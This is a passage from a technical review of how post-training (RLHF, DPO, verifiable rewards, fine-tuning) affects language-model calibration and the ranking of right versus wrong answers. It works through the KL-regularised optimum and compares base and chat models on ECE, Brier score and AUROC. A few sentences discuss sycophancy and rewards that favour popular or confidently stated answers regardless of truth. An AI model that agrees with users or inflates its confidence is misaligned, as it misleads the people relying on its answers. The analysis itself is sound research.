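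$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for *r* and substituting it into *J* gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, so *J* is highest when the divergence is zero, which confirms that the optimum is π = π\*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, and the base model's uncertainty disappears even if the reward is perfect.

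For two possible answers *a* and *b*, *Z*(*x*) cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

Training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the base model's log-odds. The effect on ranking depends on how the added amount varies from question to question.

The formula does not require the new distribution to be sharper. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the distribution is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the base model and the human responses. It also explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum under certain assumptions about preferences. Real training may stop well short of that optimum.

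### When reward follows the base model's own probabilities

Suppose the reward is α log π₀(*y*|*x*), so that responses score higher the more likely the base model found them. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This is pure sharpening. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and on a question with two options a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.6 becomes 0.69. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. If the base model was calibrated, the answers now at 0.94 are still right only 80% of the time. The order of the questions by confidence also stays the same, and temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 restores the original confidences. With more than two options the order may change, but anyone who has the probabilities of all the options can reverse the sharpening.

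A reward of this kind could come from human raters who prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they measured how strongly the base model's log probability predicted which response raters found more helpful. They estimated the strength of this effect, α, at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

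These values show that the bias exists, but we cannot use them to predict how much a given chat model's confidence should rise. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log probability per token, while the exponent applies to the probability of a whole response. Their argument also concerns responses of equal quality, such as several good jokes about coffee. When one answer is right and another wrong, the reward should also include a term for correctness, so training purely sharpens the distribution only if raters cannot tell which answer is right. This is most likely on difficult questions, where calibration matters most.

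*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a related effect, preference collapse, which can occur even when the raters are unbiased. RLHF multiplies the raters' preferences by the base model's existing preferences, so minority preferences shrink and can vanish.

Sharpening can also do more harm when answers are longer than one token. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.4 to one response that means "Sydney" and 0.2 to each of three differently worded responses that mean "Canberra". Canberra leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Squaring the four probabilities and renormalising gives Sydney 0.57 and Canberra 0.43, because Canberra's probability was spread over several wordings. Pure sharpening of whole responses can therefore change the model's answer by changing which meaning is most likely. The guarantee about ranking for questions with two fixed options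 does not carry over to free text.

### When reward follows correctness

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every question.

For example, a calibrated base model might answer 100 two-option questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 30 are right. With β = 1, confidence in the right answers rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and from 0.6 to 0.80. The five wrong answers at 0.9 stay wrong, but their confidence drops to 0.77. The 20 wrong answers at 0.6 flip to the right option, with a confidence of 0.64. Accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. Average confidence is now 0.84, which is below accuracy, so the model has become underconfident.

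Chat models are usually overconfident instead, possibly because a checker is available only during training. On a new question, the model can rely only on what it can detect itself. A calibrated base model is right on 80% of the two-option questions where it is 80% confident. If it can detect nothing that distinguishes the questions it gets right, the leading answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so training adds 0.6/β to the leading answer's log-odds. For questions at 60%, it adds only 0.2/β. With β = 0.5, the confidences rise to 0.93 and 0.69. The ranking is unchanged but the model is overconfident, much as if its raters had preferred familiar text.

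A correctness reward improves ranking only if the model learns something new about which answers are right. Even if it learns nothing new, the reward still favours always giving the most probable answer. A model that assigns one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30% gets an average reward of 0.7 if it always gives the first, but only 0.58 if it gives them 70% and 30% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* makes a similar point about benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as an error, because a guess can then raise the score but not lower it.

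*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, as the penalty weakens, the ideal optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model restricted to its right responses, with their relative probabilities intact. A real network usually cannot represent this distribution exactly, and a weak penalty then makes accuracy matter more than preserving these proportions. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them right, the filtered model gives the right outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One alternative stays close to these proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 0.88 on a single output and is right 98% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the second scores higher on the objective. For a question with one right answer, concentrating probability in this way may mostly narrow the wording, which would raise token probabilities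 more than confidence over meanings.

Some training runs drop the penalty, so the formula for the optimum does not apply to them. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) left it out of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which normally includes it. GRPO samples several responses to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They show that the reward part of its gradient widens the gap in average log probability between right and wrong responses, at the same rate for every pair. The total gap can therefore grow while the ranking gets worse. If one pair's gap goes from 1 to 5 and another's from 0.5 to −0.5, the total rises from 1.5 to 4.5, but the wrong response in the second pair now has the higher average log probability.

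In their training runs, ranking worsened as accuracy rose, but the proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee better ranking. Their measure also compares different responses to the same question, while the AUROC in selective prediction compares answers to different questions, so one can change without the other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards raises confidence and worsens overconfidence. This fits the argument about commitment but doesn't establish how such training affects ranking.

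### When reward follows confidence or popularity

A reward can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. Suppose a base model is 80% confident in its answer to one question and 60% confident in its answer to another, and the second answer is a popular misconception that raters like. If their preference adds 2 to the log-odds of the second answer, the model's confidence in it rises to 92%, above the first. No function of the new scores can correct this in general, because it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which answers received the bonus. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, could have the same effect, with a bonus that depends on what the user believes.

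Raising confidence by the same amount on every question would be less serious, since it would preserve the ranking of answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are overconfident when they assess answers that the conversation presents as their own, which could be a source of such an increase. Whether the increase is the same on every question has to be measured.

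The most direct evidence of a reward that ignores truth comes from work on stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used response pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models in which one response in each pair is better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities imply a reward.

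Without the confidence scores, both models usually preferred the better response. When the worse response claimed high confidence and the better one low confidence, they chose the worse one much more often. The cleanest comparison used two copies of the same response with different scores. Both models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the response was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, starting from versions with supervised fine-tuning. The results for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, without written reasoning, separate several effects:

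| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, supervised only | 87% | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| SciQ, standard PPO | 91% | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| SciQ, PPO with requests for confidence | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| SciQ, the same with a corrected reward model | 90% | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA, supervised only | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA, standard PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO with requests for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
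| CommonsenseQA, the same with a corrected reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, ECE fell after standard PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy rose, and AUROC fell in 6 of the 12. These results do not support their claim that standard PPO made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time. The model was never asked to state its confidence during standard PPO, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect its stated confidence.

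The bias had a clear effect when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. On SciQ, ECE barely moved from its level after supervised training, but AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, as they would if the model gave full confidence to every answer. Leng and colleagues also trained a corrected reward model to prefer high confidence only on good responses. Using it prevented the AUROC loss on SciQ and most of the loss on CommonsenseQA. Since only the reward model differed, the comparison is good evidence that a biased reward can destroy the ranking of right and wrong answers with almost no change in ECE.

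However, there was little ranking to lose, because the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.65 on every test before PPO. The result is also little evidence about token probabilities, which the appended scores did not involve. Even the stated scores may hide some remaining information, because a model that always writes "10" could still give that token a higher probability when its answer is right.

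### Why a base model should be calibrated over meanings

Theories based on reward explain how calibration might get worse, but not why base models are calibrated in the first place. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that covers full answers as well as single tokens. Like Tian and colleagues, they measure confidence as the share of sampled responses with the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that meaning is right.

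The explanation begins with cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, which is the average of −log probability for the text that actually came next. Take the questions on which a model has confidence *c* in its leading meaning, and suppose that meaning is right on a share *a* of them. Multiply the probability of every response with that meaning by *e*<sup>τ</sup> and renormalise. The average loss changes by

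$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau$$

At τ = 0 the loss has a slope of *c* − *a*, so if confidence differs from accuracy, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best adjustment lowers confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

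They next assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all versions of "Paris" less likely, it must change the probabilities for its first token, before it has chosen a wording. This improvement is therefore easy to learn only if the model knows from the start how likely it is to end up at each meaning, though it does not need to know which meaning is right.

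This predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can break calibration because the model often cannot predict where the reasoning will lead. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also break it, because they do not minimise cross-entropy. Supervised fine-tuning should be less likely to break it because it does minimise cross-entropy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites another account that also separates likelihood training from reward optimisation.

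Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with 50 responses per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones, but many instruct models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics because their most common answer was usually right but made up only a modest share of the responses.

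They also tested the condition about foresight by giving Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small amount of extra training to predict their own distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models that learned this easily tended to be calibrated, and it was generally harder to learn when the models answered with chain-of-thought.

To examine post-training more closely, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison covers only one model lineage, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

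Supervised fine-tuning can also have a larger effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured the distance between the requested and actual frequencies, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. For OLMo-2, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When they added only a fraction of the supervised update to the base model's weights, the distance grew with the fraction. More pretraining did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of additional tokens without instructions, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruct version.

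Choosing at random on request is a different task from answering a question, so these results do not refute the theory. Cross-entropy training also fits a model's probabilities only to the data it is currently training on. If the demonstrations always give one decisive response, a model can fit them well and still become overconfident on other data.

Jang and colleagues also found that the chat model GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to sample from. Its samples were an average distance of about 0.5 from the target distribution, while the probabilities it wrote down were only 0.03 away. This gap overstates what the model knew, because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. On opinion surveys, where the prompt did not state them, the distances from the real human responses were 0.46 for samples and 0.22 for written probabilities. A model can evidently give a narrow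 range of answers while knowing of a wider one, at least when the answers are other people's opinions.

### Which theories leave the ranking intact

The theory of semantic calibration does not predict how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. The adjustments in its proof depend only on the model's confidence, so ruling them out sets the reliability term of the Brier score to zero but does not constrain resolution. Model C, which gives 0.7 to every answer, would meet this condition. When post-training removes the guarantee of calibration, the theory does not predict whether the new errors preserve the order of the answers.

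The theories based on reward do make predictions:

| What post-training does | Confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards responses that the base model found likely | Too high | Unchanged with two fixed options; otherwise it can change |
| Rewards correctness, but the model learns nothing new about which answers are right | Too high | Unchanged with two fixed options |
| Rewards correctness, and the model learns to recognise right answers | Too high or too low | Can improve |
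| Rewards confident statements equally on all questions | Too high | Unchanged until the scores saturate |
| Rewards popular or agreeable answers regardless of truth | Too high on the favoured answers | Can get worse |

Only some of these mechanisms support the claim that post-training changes only the scale of confidence, and several of them have probably affected any real chat model. Comparing base and chat models on two-option questions where both give the same answer would help distinguish the mechanisms. If post-training only sharpens the probabilities, both models should have the same AUROC on these questions. A higher AUROC for the chat model would suggest that it had learned something about its errors, while a lower one would suggest saturation or a reward that favoured some answers regardless of truth.

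## Calibration error measured before and after post-training

Most of these theories predict that post-training makes a model overconfident, however it affects the ranking of right and wrong answers. Researchers can test this by measuring the same model before and after post-training. Most such comparisons show a change in the same direction, but they differ on its size and on which stage of training causes it.

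### The GPT-4 figure

The best-known comparison is a pair of reliability plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model's plot stayed close to the diagonal, and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed the same problem a year earlier in a model trained with RLHF, but only in a quick side experiment. The GPT-4 plots became the standard evidence. In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still cited OpenAI for the claim that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

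An ECE of 0.074 looks small, partly because of how OpenAI scored the answers. Each question counts four times, once for each option, with the model's probability for that option as the confidence. If a model puts all its probability on one option every time and is right on a share *a* of the questions, a quarter of the entries have a confidence of 1 and a gap of 1 − *a* between confidence and accuracy. The other three quarters have a confidence of 0 and a gap of (1 − *a*)/3, because the right option is among them whenever the model is wrong. The ECE is therefore (1 − *a*)/2. GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU was 86.4%, which would give an ECE of 0.068 by this formula. If the chat model was about that accurate on the subset, its calibration error was roughly as large as if it had put all its probability on one option every time.

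OpenAI did not say which questions were in the subset or how accurate either version was on them. It also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, so outsiders cannot tell which stage of post-training worsened calibration. Accuracy probably changed little, since the two versions averaged 73.7% and 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

### Six recent pairs

In a newer study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Mario Sanz-Guerrero, Manuel Mager and Katharina von der Wense compared the base and instruct versions of six publicly downloadable models on MMLU. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave the answer letters. They also ran each instruct model with and without its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant messages, because earlier studies had tested instruct models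 only in the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct without template | ECE, instruct with template | Last ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 89% |
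| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 96% |

The last column compares each instruct model's ECE with its error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it gave every answer full confidence. On average, post-training and the template together raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and ECE by 0.158. The template accounted for only 0.027 of the increase in ECE, so most of it came from post-training. The prompt's wording also differed slightly between the two formats, which makes the template's share less certain.

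In every family, the larger model has the smaller ECE after post-training. Larger models also make fewer errors, so they have less room to be overconfident. The ratio of ECE to error rate varies little with model size but differs greatly between families. A model with full confidence in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The ECE is a little over half the error rate for both Llama models and almost equal to it for both Gemma models. The families differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison cannot show which part of training is responsible.

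### Checking how the table was scored

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did, but their results are consistent with scoring only the top answer. They report an ECE of 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. A fully confident model with 58% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.42 if only the top answer were scored, and about 0.21 if all four options were.

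The table must describe top answers only, because the Brier score of 0.416 is too high to be an average over all four options. In such an average, a wrong answer can contribute at most 0.5, when all the probability is on one wrong option, and a right answer can contribute at most 0.19, when the four probabilities are nearly equal. At 58% accuracy, the score could not exceed about 0.32. The table's ECEs are therefore not on the same scale as GPT-4's 0.074.

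With top-answer scoring, if a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Gemma's ECE of 0.42 at 58% accuracy therefore means an average confidence of about 1. The reported value is slightly above the 0.419 that full confidence would give. This can happen if a few low-confidence answers were right more often than their confidence implied, since ECE counts gaps in both directions. Underconfidence alone could not produce an ECE this high, because the top of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, which limits the gap to 0.33 at 58% accuracy.

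The test also appears to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the original table correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285, the size of MMLU's development set, which has five questions per subject. MMLU's full test set has about 14,000. If the test used 285 questions, Qwen3 30B's improvement in accuracy amounts to five more right answers.

Because ECE is biased upward in small samples, a perfectly calibrated model with 285 answers spread evenly over seven bins would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Most of the base models are therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. The bias is smaller for an instruct model with most of its answers in one bin, so the small sample probably makes the increase in ECE after post-training look smaller than it is.

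### Asking for confidence directly

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model one option at a time as the proposed answer and asked how likely that option was to be right. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "true", a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The ECEs from this experiment cover all four options, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

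| Average ECE over six models | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruct, answer shown as the model's own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruct, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Post-training made all three measures worse on average, but the base models' percentages and phrases were already badly calibrated. Base models' reputation for good calibration comes from their token probabilities. Gemma 3 4B changed the most, with its ECE for the probability of "true" rising from 0.021 to 0.655. Only a quarter of the options are right, so the instruct version must have given "true" an average probability of about 0.9 across right and wrong options.

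The last two rows show what the paper calls ownership bias. Instruct models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than in the user's. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, where ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers shown as the model's own. The experiment assigned the models every option in turn, so they had not necessarily chosen these answers. For the percentages and phrases, the prompt also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

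The paper's scatter plots suggest that ownership raises some confidences more than others, so it could affect the ranking. The increase was largest for a group of wrong answers that had confidences near 0 when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also saw no clear separation between the confidences of right and wrong answers. They judged this by eye from the pooled results of all six instruct models, without the same plot for base models, so this observation cannot show that post-training removed an earlier separation.

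### Which stage does the damage

Downloaded pairs of base and chat models show only the start and end of post-training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B themselves for three epochs (passes through the data) on one of two instruction sets, cut to the same size. Alpaca contains instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, while OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They measured ECE on MMLU, on next-token prediction in ordinary text, and on predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia passages.

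Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three tasks, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and calibration worsened with further epochs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's responses are too uniform because the dataset was built from only 175 example tasks, and their plots of response meanings show tighter clusters for Alpaca. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, largely prevented this increase in calibration error. On MMLU, the model fully trained on OpenAssistant and the LoRA model trained on Alpaca were both better calibrated than LLaMA itself after one epoch, but these improvements were temporary.

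They then applied PPO to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further rise in ECE over three epochs. This is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because they used LoRA for this stage too, and LoRA had already limited the damage from instruction tuning. The model was also badly calibrated before PPO began, so the result is a poor guide to what RLHF would do to a well-calibrated one.

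In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral-7B models were well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning and poorly calibrated after DPO. Both results can be right, because a small, repetitive instruction set may be a poor match for the test questions. Zhu and colleagues also measured single-token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between sampled answers. Both stages seem able to cause overconfidence, and how much each contributes probably depends on the data and intensity of training.

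### Confidence without knowledge

A model can have low calibration error without knowing much. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, all of them were only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower confidences.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested Pythia and Dolly, a family of instruction-tuned models built on Pythia. They gave the models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The test had more than 18,000 sentences, including paraphrases.

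| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25% | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 7B | 24% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 23% | 0.15 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 12B | 21% | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, with a maximum of 1.39 when all four are equally likely. The Pythia models were guessing, and their near-maximum entropy reflected that. The Dolly models were no more accurate, but their figures imply average confidences of about 0.60 and 0.78. None of this extra confidence can reflect greater skill at the task.

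The comparison is clear evidence for the first proposition, that post-training raises confidence by more than accuracy. It gives almost no evidence about the second, because a model that guesses at random can barely rank right answers above wrong ones even before post-training. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also classify a model they call "qwen-7b-base" as instruction-tuned, which had an ECE of 0.49 at 33% accuracy. If the name is correct, it is an overconfident base model and an exception to the usual pattern.

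### How general the increase is

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls poor calibration after preference training a universal issue, which is too strong if it means that every further stage of training makes ECE worse. The first-epoch improvements are one counterexample, and Leng and colleagues found that standard PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in most of their tests of Llama3-8B. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, did not consistently change their calibration. That is a different kind of training, so the result may not apply to the step from base to chat model. On multiple-choice questions, however, ECE rose from the base model to the finished chat model in GPT-4 and in all six of the recent pairs.

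### Different rankings behind the same scores

None of these studies reports an AUROC for both versions, and their other measures cannot replace it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report Brier scores, which rose from 0.171 to 0.201 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the increase could come from worse calibration, worse ranking or both. Two invented models, D and E, show how large this ambiguity can be. Each answers 300 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

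| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers | confidence 0.92, 88% right | confidence 1.00, 83% right |
| 100 answers | confidence 0.73, 31% right | confidence 0.57, 41% right |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Resolution | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

D and E both match the published accuracy, ECE and Brier score of the Llama 3.1 8B instruct model. The base model's figures imply a resolution of at least about 0.067. If the instruct model resembles D, post-training may have worsened only calibration and left resolution unchanged. If it resembles E, resolution fell by at least 0.028, and no rescaling of the confidence scores would restore it.

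Gemma 3 4B's scores are even less informative about its ranking. Its Brier score is 0.416, close to the 0.419 it would get if it were fully confident in every answer. Most of its answers must therefore fall in the top confidence bin, and checking whether the right answers there still rank above the wrong ones would require the unrounded probabilities or the logits.

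## Ranking measured before and after post-training

Only a measure of ranking distinguishes model D from model E. Several studies have measured ranking, or something close to it, in both the base and chat versions of the same model. One concludes that post-training preserves the ranking, two others report losses on related measures, and the most recent finds no clear change in one model and an improvement in another. The studies used different scores, prompts and grading methods, which explains much of the disagreement.

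### Llama 2 on five question sets

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares the base and RLHF versions of Meta's Llama 2 on five datasets. A model must answer TriviaQA and SciQA questions from memory, while CoQA supplies a paragraph that contains the answer. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

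They computed three scores from token probabilities. The simplest is the negative log-likelihood of the response *s*, summed over its *L* tokens:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

Predictive entropy averages this sum over several sampled responses to the same question. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. The fourth score is the number of hedge words, such as "perhaps", and doesn't use the probabilities. For all four, a lower value means more confidence. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the base model, then that of the RLHF model.

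| Questions | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | Sequence likelihood | Hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
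| Average | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.53 |

The RLHF model was also more confident, and its samples differed less in meaning. Tomani and colleagues conclude that RLHF changes the model's probabilities but preserves its awareness of uncertainty. The averages support this conclusion, since 12 of the 15 AUROCs based on probabilities rose after RLHF.

The individual results are less reassuring because the AUROC of semantic entropy fell by 0.11 on CoQA, as much as it rose on StrategyQA. The base model ranked its answers best on CoQA, so its AUROC had the most room to fall there. The GSM8K results are weak evidence either way, because semantic and predictive entropy were near chance for both versions of the model.

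Tomani and colleagues give no margins of error and don't state which size of Llama 2 the table describes. They also compared the 70-billion-parameter versions. Each was sometimes better than the other, and the RLHF model had only a slight advantage in sequence likelihood. In the table that advantage averages 0.12, so it may depend on the model's size or the prompt.

### How much of the gain comes from format

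Sequence likelihood improved the most after RLHF, but the base model's probabilities already contained useful information about its errors that the likelihood of a single response didn't capture. On SciQA, the base model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73, while its sequence likelihood ranked its answers no better than chance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that RLHF taught the model much about its own errors.

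Response length could explain this. The sum grows with every token, and a base model has not been trained to stop once it has answered. Suppose it gives a right answer with probability 0.8, which contributes 0.2 to the sum, then adds an unnecessary sentence that contributes 10, for a total of 10.2. If it gives a wrong answer to another question with probability 0.3 and stops, the sum is 1.2, so the wrong answer ranks higher. A chat model that answers in a consistent format avoids much of this noise.

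Tomani and colleagues' figures for another dataset are consistent with this explanation. On questions the models answered wrongly, the average sum was 25.3 for the base model and 11.2 for the RLHF model. Longer responses and lower confidence in each token would both raise the sum, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the difference is due to length. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens would have made the comparison fairer.

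Grading adds further noise. Tomani and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer. They compared this method with human judgement on 200 responses from each of two datasets:

| | TriviaQA | SciQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to humans | 87.5% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy according to the containment rule | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy if the response must match exactly | 14.5% | 2.5% |

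On SciQA, the rule marked 35% of the responses wrong, but humans marked only 23% wrong, so at least a third of the responses the rule marked wrong were correct answers worded differently. Such labeling mistakes tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5, and they may affect the base and chat versions differently. The rule can accept a rambling response from a base model because it happens to contain the reference answer, and reject a correct paraphrase from a chat model.

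Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the gain in ranking on TriviaQA. The base and post-trained models both had an accuracy-coverage area of 0.94, and this area rises with both accuracy and ranking. If the base model ranked its answers less well, it was therefore probably more accurate. On SciQA the area rose from 0.77 to 0.83 while the AUROC of semantic entropy barely changed, which suggests that only accuracy improved. Both inferences assume that the areas and the AUROCs describe the same models.

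### Unanswerable questions and unsafe responses

Tomani and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Here RLHF made two of the probability scores worse and the hedge words better:

| Score | Base AUROC | RLHF AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.64 | 0.59 |
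| Sequence likelihood | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Hedge words | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The RLHF model used an average of 4.8 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.9 on answerable ones that it got wrong, compared with 4.4 and 1.8 for the base model. Hedging already reflected answerability before RLHF, and RLHF slightly widened the gap. Based on sequence likelihood alone, the RLHF model would appear to have lost this distinction, but its hedging still showed it.

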